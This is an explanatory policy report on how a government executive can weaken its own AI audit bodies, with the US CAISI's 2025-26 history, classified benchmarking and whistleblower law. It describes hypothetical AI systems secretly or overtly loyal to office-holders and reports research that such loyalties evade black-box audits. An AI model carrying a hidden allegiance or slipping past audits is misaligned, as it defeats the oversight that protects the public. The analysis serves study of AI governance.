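# Government AI auditors subordinate to an executive that might seek power

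## How an executive can influence an audit of its own AI

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies and use them in policing, intelligence, defence and ordinary administration. The FBI, for example, runs algorithms over thousands of tip-line calls a day to rate how threatening and credible each one is, according to *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on AI and presidential power. Some governments also run audit bodies, which are units that test AI models and report what they find. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026), a division of the Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of a government department. Both sit inside the executive branch, the part of government that a president or prime minister runs.

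Government AI auditors' subordination to the executive raises few problems when they test a company's product for flaws that the government would want to know about. The problem is serious if the product's flaw is that it serves the incumbent group (the people who control the executive at a given time, or a faction among them). Those people choose the head of the audit body, fund it, decide what it may see and publish, and write the rules it applies.

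### AI that obeys the head of state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a leader could exploit such a product. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and too few may comply if the orders are plainly illegal. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. If AI systems did the work of those commanders and did whatever the ruler told them to do, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

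In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described an executive coup as one in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office one at a time, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters and changing the law, until the old legal order is gone. His main example was Venezuela. Leaders who attempt this have so far had to hold a coalition together and give its members justifications they can accept. AI that simply follows instructions would reduce that need. The extreme case is a military robot that fully replaces a soldier. Davidson thought that current US law might allow its makers to program it to obey only the commander in chief.

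In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out that people inside government also exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, but expect that AI systems in the same jobs would not speak up by default, because engineers would build them to guard government secrets.

A loyal AI is an AI system that puts the interests of one person or group, its principal, above the law and its stated purpose. The loyalty is overt if it is written openly into the system's instructions or specification, and secret if the system hides it from users and testers. Forethought illustrates overt loyalty with a popular president who orders AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead. In a second scenario,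 a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state pushes hard for them to obey him as commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly settles which comes first, so the robots would carry out some of his illegal orders.

Making an AI secretly loyal takes more technical work than making it openly loyal. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies most likely to do it, because they have so much power over how their companies build a model, though someone could also insert a secret loyalty on behalf of a government official or a foreign adversary. A head of state would usually find open loyalty easier to get, because he has authority over the ministries and can ask for obedience as part of the normal chain of command.

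These scenarios are illustrations that assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and none describes a real case of a government ordering loyal AI. Leaders also have everyday reasons to want obedient software. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, which agencies use to check every memo against his likely opinion. An administration might want such a model just to get its policies carried out. An auditor would have to distinguish a system built for that purpose from one built for personal loyalty, and the clearest evidence would be how the system behaves when the leader's wishes conflict with the law.

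### An auditor who works for the suspect

The more familiar worry is that a company might hide in its product an allegiance to its own chief executive. The ministry that bought the product and the head of government would both want to know about this, and the audit body's superiors could demand records from the company, withhold payment or cancel the contract. If the product serves the head of government instead, the person with the most authority to force disclosure has the most to lose from it. The supplier may not object either, because it delivered what the customer ordered.

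Outsiders would struggle to do the audit instead. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about how the government uses their models, Forethought notes, and legislatures often lack both access and technical capacity. Rozenshtein adds that Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to oversee secret programmes. So the only auditor with access to the model may be one inside the executive, and it would have that access because of its position there. O'Keefe and colleagues treat it as an open research question whether an oversight body can have enough insight into the executive and still be independent enough of the president.

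The 2025 Forethought report by Davidson and his co-authors recommends that AI companies share information about their models and safeguards with executive officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Sharing information with this range of recipients is a good check on a company's chief executive but a weaker one on a head of government, who commands the officials and, in Britain and America, the institute as well. But the report also recommends that the legislature have technical capacity, and that audits for secret loyalties preferably be done by independent third parties.

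### Four powers and six steps

An executive can have the power to appoint and remove an audit body's officials, set its budget, classify information, and set the standard that its audits apply. Legislatures sometimes limit the removal power with removal protection, a law that lets an official be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. However, the US Supreme Court has let the president remove the heads of several "independent" agencies without cause, according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026).

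An audit can be divided into six steps. The auditors obtain the model, choose what to look for, test the model, write up the results and send the report, and then somebody acts on it. All six steps have to succeed, so an executive that wants the audit to fail needs to stop only one.

| Power | Steps it can stop | How |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | All six | A director who fears dismissal can decline to ask, test, write or send, and a more pliable successor can approve the system |
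| Budget | Obtain, test | The auditors lack the machines to run the model or the people to examine it |
| Classification | Obtain, send, act | Auditors without clearance cannot see the model, and outsiders without clearance cannot read the report or respond to it |
| Setting the standard | Choose, write up, act | Loyalty is missing from the list of faults, or counts as a merit, so the report contains no failure to act on |

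In a hypothetical case, a security ministry buys a language model to read tips from the public, rank them by urgency and draft surveillance requests. The model has an overt loyalty to the minister, whose office gives it a standing written instruction that the minister's directions override the advice of the ministry's lawyers. It also has a secret, undocumented loyalty that makes it rank accusations against the president's allies below identical accusations against other people. The audit body has twelve staff and belongs to another department. The president appointed its director and can dismiss her.

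The minister's auditors first have to obtain the model, but the ministry offers them only a login to a chat window. Forethought argues that an effective search for secret loyalties also requires access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code, its change history, and other logs. The ministry answers that all of this is secret and that only three of the twelve auditors hold the right clearance. The auditors also need to know that they are testing the same copy the ministry uses. Forethought proposes taking a digital fingerprint of the model right after training and storing it in several safe places, so that any later tampering shows. The fingerprint would not reveal the minister's instruction, because the ministry feeds that text to the finished model without changing the model itself.

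An executive can also influence what auditors look for. Suppose the audit standard covers accuracy, resistance to hackers and protection of personal data, but not loyalty to office-holders. If a revised standard rewarded responsiveness to ministerial direction, an overt instruction to be loyal to office-holders would improve the model's score. If an auditor proposed comparing how the model treats the president's allies with how it treats everybody else, the director, wary of displeasing those who appointed her, could rule that the test was outside the audit's mandate. Nobody would have given an improper order, and a later inquiry would find only a disagreement about scope.

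Suppose she agrees to the test. The real tips are secret, so the auditors invent 400 pairs of tips, identical except that one accuses an ally of the president and the other accuses somebody else. The model ranks the two tips in each pair. If it had no preference, it would put the tip about the ally second in about 200 pairs, but it does so in 290, far more than chance would explain. With a smaller budget, the auditors might have missed this. If they had tested only 20 pairs, they might have seen a split of 14 to 6, and a model with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about one time in nine.

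The first draft of the report opens with the figure of 290. The director moves it to an annex, calls it "variation between subject groups" and recommends further study. If she refused to soften the draft, the president could replace her with someone who would. She can also use the standard to justify the change, because it sets no pass mark for such a comparison, so the auditors cannot write that the model failed.

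An audit body's reporting line is the person or institution to which it must send its findings. In this case that is the security ministry, which classifies the report, so the legislature may never learn that the report exists. A reporting line can also change without a change in the law. For example, CAISI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

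Finally, the minister reads the report and puts the model into service. He breaks no rule, because he doesn't need the audit body's sign-off to deploy it. If he did, the director could hold the model back until the president replaced her. The legislature could cut off funding if it had seen the report.

Interference early in this sequence is harder to notice than interference late in it. A missing line in a standard looks like an oversight, whereas a director who is fired the week after she finishes a report can tell people what happened. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still defends them because some need more than one person's consent to remove, other powerful people may fight to keep the rest, and many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. By that argument, an audit body that forces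 the executive to act late and openly has some value even if it can't stop the executive.

### Naming the suspect

Many audits are black-box audits, in which auditors question a model without examining its internals. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found in small samples that such audits almost never detected a model's secret loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model served, and that detection rates stayed low even then.

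Lamerton and Roger did not study government auditors, so this paragraph is an inference from their result. If auditors have to start from a guess about the principal, an auditor who is not allowed to name her own superior as a suspect will struggle to find a loyalty to him. The plausible principals of the security ministry's model are the supplier's chief executive, a foreign state, the minister and the president. The director can easily approve tests for the first two. A test for loyalty to the minister or the president looks like an accusation against her employers, and she has no evidence for it until she has run the test.

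A standing rule could require every government model to go through the same comparison for a fixed list of office-holders, including the head of government, so that no auditor would have to pick a name. But the incumbent group writes the standard and could remove the rule. Auditors with full access to the training data and the model's internals may also depend less on a good first guess, which is another reason why access through a chat window is a poor substitute.

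### An auditor who answers to nobody

If no politician had any hold over the audit body, it could obstruct an elected government. The US Supreme Court has reasoned that the president must oversee the execution of the laws because the whole nation elects him. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks this is a poor argument for complete presidential control, but he acknowledges that career officials can slow directives down, misread guidance or quietly resist. O'Keefe and colleagues, despite their worries, see significant benefits in a president who is better able to carry out his policies.

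Auditors can behave like the officials he describes. Suppose a party wins an election on a promise to pursue tax evasion by the wealthy, and the tax office buys a model to choose whom to investigate. Auditors who dislike the policy could call the model's new priorities loyalty to the governing party and keep ordering more tests. Voters would have no way to remove these auditors. The auditors might be sincere, because a model that follows a minister's lawful policy can behave for months just like one that is loyal to the minister.

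Forethought finds the same problem in deciding who should interpret an AI system's rules when they are unclear. A committee could do it, but if very capable and widely deployed systems deferred to it completely, it could stage a coup of its own. Courts interpret the law without posing this danger, because people would stop obeying a court whose rulings became unreasonable enough.

The objection is strongest at the sixth step. If an audit body may test any government model and send its findings outside the executive, but cannot halt a deployment, ministers still make the decision, though the body can embarrass them, even unfairly. If deployment requires the body's approval, somebody must be able to overrule it. If only the president can do so, the director in the example is in the same position as before. Legislators, other agencies or an allied government could share the task of overruling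 it, but each would need access to secrets and would be able to cause delay.

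## The United States AI testing centre, 2025 to 2026

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a government audit body for AI. In 2026 the White House intervened in its leadership, publications and reporting line. These disputes show how much control an executive can exert over such a body without asking the legislature. None of them concerned loyal AI, however, and CAISI mostly tests models that companies plan to sell to the general public.

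### A centre that no statute protects

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which came out of an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into CAISI. NIST listed its new tasks, which included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping ensure US dominance of international AI standards. By March 2026, according to a NIST presentation (2026), its focus areas were AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from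 adversaries.

Lutnick was openly using the power to set the standard. "Secure deployment" is vague enough to cover a test of whether a model favours an office-holder, but nothing on the list requires such a test.

Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress, because no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI's staff. Companies voluntarily sign agreements that let CAISI examine their models, often before release, and CAISI gives them feedback. A company that declined to sign could stop an audit at the first step, when the auditors try to obtain the model.

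CAISI has one link to the government's own software, a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. But the assessments that NIST lists alongside the memorandum are of models as companies released them, before any agency adds its own instructions.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he started as CAISI's director. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as a firing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried in June, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. The difference matters little for CAISI's director because the centre has no statutory basis.

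Neither article quotes an official reason. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials thought the cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Burns had no time to produce a finding anyone could object to, so if those officials are right, he lost the job because of where he used to work. An executive that screens auditors by their past employers may never need to interfere with their reports.

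Chris Fall replaced him and stayed for three months. In July, a Commerce Department spokesman confirmed Fall's resignation on the record in Axios' *Scoop*, and an unnamed department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. Axios reported no pressure on Fall.

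Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had none. Without a permanent director, a small unit has nobody whose main job is to argue for it.

Fall's time in office also showed that CAISI's results counted for little, because the administration could ignore them without having to interfere with the auditors. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

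### The instruction to stop publishing

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from the website without explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Both accounts could be true if Commerce was following White House instructions. The removal did not by itself cancel the agreements, and two people who knew CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

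Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It directed the Treasury and the security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A week later, it was reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times attributes this to unnamed people, who also said that some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. Her quoted remarks neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

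The officials may have had a legitimate security reason, since a public account of what a model can break into could help an attacker. But they did not need to classify anything. CAISI has no legal duty to publish, so an ordinary instruction was enough, and anyone there who considered refusing could look to what had happened to Burns two months earlier.

The centre still published some work after the June instruction, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists later items on three models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI jointly released the Kimi K3 report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, a week after the model came out. They had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step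 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

All three models are Chinese. An American government loses nothing by publishing the weaknesses of a rival's product, so these reports are poor evidence of how it would treat a finding that embarrassed it. They are also poor evidence that the halt was designed to shield American companies. When Senator Ted Budd objected to the halt, he cited two earlier CAISI evaluations, both of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the instruction after a few weeks.

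### A third name and a second chain of command

In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the government's websites adopted the term. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has used it since at least the page's 30 September revision. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change looks cosmetic, since the passage about international standards on the centre's NIST page is the same except that "SI" replaces "AI".

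The change in who manages the centre matters more. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people who make AI decisions. An unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would place the invitation in about April, the month of Burns's removal, and would help explain why Cairncross was giving CAISI instructions in June.

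On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. This may be the arrangement that The Information described or a looser one alongside it. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. The article calls the centre "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, which overstates its independence, because the head of NIST runs it and no statute separates it from the secretary.

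An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a formal one, because a formal transfer produces an order or an organisation chart that a congressional committee can request. If staff brief a White House office by telephone, outsiders may never learn who saw a finding first, or whether anyone asked for changes before the report reached Commerce.

Meanwhile, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which reports to him and his chief of staff. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, none from the Commerce Department: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Much of the checking may pass to auditors hired by the companies. Under a voluntary accord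 signed with Trump in September, the companies promised to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report.

The evidence for these events varies a good deal in quality.

| Event | Power used | Official reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
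| New name and mission, June 2025 | Setting the standard | Promotion of American AI and standards | NIST's own pages |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Appointment and removal | None in the press accounts | Several outlets agree on the removal; the motive comes from unnamed officials |
| Withdrawal of the announcement, May | Ordinary instruction | None | The removal was visible to anyone; the White House's part in it comes from unnamed people |
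| Halt to publication, June | Ordinary instruction | Only a general statement about cooperation | Unnamed people; NIST's list shows that some reports still came out |
| Fall's departure and an acting head, July | Appointment | The post was always temporary | Spokespeople confirmed the change on the record; the reason comes from an unnamed official |
| Second new name, autumn | Naming, with no visible change of mission | The president's preferred term | NIST's own pages |
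| White House reporting, October and November | Change of reporting line | Coordination problems | Unnamed current and former officials |

### The budget

CAISI's appropriation is $10 million a year. Transformer reports that it also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal computer systems. CAISI receives the loan over two years, so it has about $15 million in 2026.

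The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. Most of the difference comes from whether the loan is counted as American funding. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

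General budget law governs who can withhold this money. Congress appropriates it, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, releases it to departments in portions. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 bars a president from cancelling spending on his own authority, but he may delay some of it and ask Congress to cancel the rest. Departments can also shift money between activities within one appropriation, but often must notify the appropriations committees of larger shifts. Lutnick's freedom to redirect CAISI's $10 million therefore depends partly on whether Congress wrote that figure into the law itself or only into the accompanying explanatory report, which binds him less.

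The Technology Modernization Fund loan is more exposed to executive pressure. A board chaired by an OMB official chooses which projects the fund supports, and the fund pays in stages as a project meets its milestones. An executive that disliked CAISI's work could delay a payment more easily than it could fight Congress over an appropriation. Neither the Associated Press nor Transformer reports that anyone has done either.

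### Letters from Congress

Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, less than three weeks after the news of the publication halt. He supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing models. He asked them to let CAISI continue its mission alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish. He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies and warn them away from unsafe Chinese models. He did not ask for an explanation or set a deadline.

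On 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the testing agreements from the website and the block on assessments. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director, and whether the centre would continue testing those models for propaganda. Lutnick had until 1 September to reply.

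A complaint from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, makes a full reply seem unlikely. In October she wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or produced a single responsive document, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). But her complaint covers only her own requests, and her press release does not mention CAISI, so neither shows whether Lutnick answered Khanna or whether Cairncross and Kratsios answered Budd.

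Khanna and Lofgren wrote as members of the minority party, which can ask questions but cannot normally issue a subpoena on its own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections, and they have promised investigations into AI companies and government technology, among many other subjects. They will hold the majority from January 2027 and may well get the documents. But the election came five months after the publication halt, and if the president's party had kept its majorities, Democrats would have had to keep requesting the documents by letter.

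CAISI's other defenders included companies whose models it tests. OpenAI publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, according to the Hindustan Times. The company had an interest in the outcome, because security agencies might judge a model risky and slow its release.

### The case for moving closer to the president

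Some people think CAISI could become more prominent, and perhaps better funded, if the new arrangement brings its officials closer to Trump. The dispute over Anthropic's models supports this view, because CAISI had the technical knowledge but was far from the people making the decisions. The example of UK AISI also supports it, since the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, even though it too lacks regulatory powers.

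This argument is good when the auditors are looking for flaws in a company's product, and the Commerce Department, which exists to promote business, may be a worse place for safety testing. The argument fails if the flaw is loyalty to the president or his allies. Better access could then make things worse, since it would give the White House time to prepare a response before anyone else knew about the flaw.

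The Associated Press describes critics who fear instead that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, said that by putting intelligence and defence officials in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. That framing would make it easier to classify an audit later, whatever its subject.

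### No altered finding, but a missing test

This coverage contains no report that an official changed a CAISI finding. The removal of Burns and the June halt are good evidence that the White House has power over the centre and is willing to use it, but much weaker evidence that it would use that power to hide a flaw in its own AI. The reported motives were a feud with a company, rivalry between officials and concern about security, all of which could arise in a government that was not seeking power.

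The closest thing to an altered finding is the omission of results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and follow its censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". According to a press report that Khanna cites, CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer include such results. He does not allege that any published result was false. CAISI may have run the tests without publishing the results, or it may not have run them. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber capabilities, but this may be because it was done in haste, since the testers called it preliminary and ran a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

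Of CAISI's known work, its check for whether a model shades its answers in favour of a ruling party most resembles a test for loyal AI. The testers could adapt the method to American office-holders, but the Action Plan asked for the test only where the ruling party was foreign. If Khanna's information is right, even that test disappeared from the published reports without a public explanation, and the gap drew attention only through a press report and a congressman's letter.

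## Classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409

While White House officials were telling CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, other agencies were developing secret tests for AI models. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's June order, gave them 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", which the government hopes to examine before its release. The leading role went to the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

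| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmarks and design the voluntary framework | The treasury secretary; the defence secretary, through the NSA director; the homeland security secretary, through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science adviser; the commerce secretary, through the NIST director |
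| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and other Pentagon representatives |
| Select "trusted partners" for early access | The government, together with the developers | Nobody named |

NIST has a say in building the benchmarks but no listed role in the determination. The order's wording suggests the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. His advisers cannot overrule him, and two of them work in the White House.

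Under the voluntary framework, companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The period was originally 90 days, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

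Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, because the order requires the agency to do it whether or not they cooperate. But a company could withhold an unreleased model, and the NSA would have to wait for its public release to test it.

Companies may feel more pressure from the government's other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a filing by the legal advocacy group Protect Democracy. The bureau lifted the controls 18 days later. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary scheme "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". After seeing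 what happened to Anthropic, a company might well feel obliged to accept an invitation from the NSA.

### Rules that only the companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official told The Next Web that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting in Washington the next day to review it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows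 that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that the framework was probably not secret in the legal sense because officials had already shown it to private companies. Section 3 supports the first point, since the word "classified" appears only in connection with the benchmarks. If the group is right, the White House kept the framework from the public simply by not publishing it, as it had done with CAISI's assessments.

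### Testing for loyalty in the same way

Section 3 concerns cyber capability and does not cover whose interests a model serves. But a government that wanted to test models for loyalty might copy the arrangement, since the agencies, secure rooms and cleared staff would already exist.

The tests would come too early to catch many overt loyalties. Section 3 covers models that companies are preparing to release, but the security ministry in the earlier example added the minister's standing instruction to a finished product. A ministry could also avoid the tests by building on an open model. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the framework applies only to models whose code companies keep private.

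If the supplier agreed to submit the model, testing could reveal in time a secret loyalty that the supplier had trained into it. Whether the model passed would then depend on the threshold. The ministry's model put the tip about the president's ally second in 290 of 400 pairs. If the NSA director had set the threshold at 300, the model would pass, and outsiders couldn't object that the threshold was too lenient because they wouldn't know what it was. The president can also replace the director. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from the post in April 2025, and the Pentagon gave no reason.

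National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June, applies more directly to the government's own AI because it covers the systems that the security agencies use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and must operate lawfully. The ministry's model would fail the legal requirement if the minister used it to override the law, but an assessor could count its obedience to him as steerability. If the benchmark were classified, outsiders could not tell whether the assessor had given more weight to legality or to steerability.

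### Who may classify a finding

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets the president, the vice-president, agency heads and officials with written authority classify information. They must judge that disclosing it could damage national security and that it falls into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. Anyone who later reuses the information must keep its classification marking, so a single decision to classify a benchmark can cover every later report that reveals a score.

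The same order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. This would rule out protecting the president by classifying a finding that a security system favours the president's allies. But the rule depends on the official's motive, and such a finding also describes a weakness in the system. An official could cite that weakness as the reason for classifying the finding and not mention protecting the president.

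The executive branch mostly enforces classification rules itself. An employee with authorised access can challenge a marking within the agency and then appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. The Information Security Oversight Office, a small unit of the National Archives, can require an agency to declassify something, but the agency can appeal to the president. Officials who knowingly misclassify information can lose their jobs, though this is unlikely. In 2011 J. William Leonard, who had once run the oversight office, complained to it that the NSA had wrongly classified a document that prosecutors used against Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had objected to waste at the agency. The office rejected the complaint the following year.

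Courts are the main outside check. In a Freedom of Information Act case, a judge can read a document in private and order its release if the government classified it improperly. But judges usually defer to an agency's prediction that release would cause harm, and a plaintiff has to know enough about the document to ask for it. The president can also rewrite Executive Order 13526, which sets the classification rules, without a vote in Congress.

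### Who in Congress may read it

Members of Congress do not need security clearances because their office gives them access, but in practice the executive and the committees' rules determine who sees what. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. He can restrict notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight people, who are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee.

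An NSA test of a commercial model might count as cybersecurity work rather than an intelligence activity. The armed services committees also oversee the NSA and could ask for the results. But a committee is unlikely to ask about a test it doesn't know about, and Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to tell it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order for providing neither an unclassified summary for Congress nor a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

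A legislator who read about a suppressed finding could do more with it than an official could. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate could still have disciplined him, and agencies may share less with a committee after a member discloses secrets this way.

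### How an analyst could report a suppressed finding

If an NSA analyst found that a model favours the president's allies and her superiors shelved the classified result, she might go to prison for giving it to a newspaper. A CAISI employee who leaked an unclassified result might lose her job but probably wouldn't go to prison, so classification makes a leak of the same finding much less likely.

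Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, she can lawfully take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, she may go to the committees herself, but she must first notify the agency head and follow his directions on handling secrets.

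The definition of an urgent concern covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An order to delete the analyst's result and tell a committee that the model had passed would qualify. If her superiors instead moved the result to an annex and recommended further study, as the director did in the earlier example, they could call the dispute a disagreement about method.

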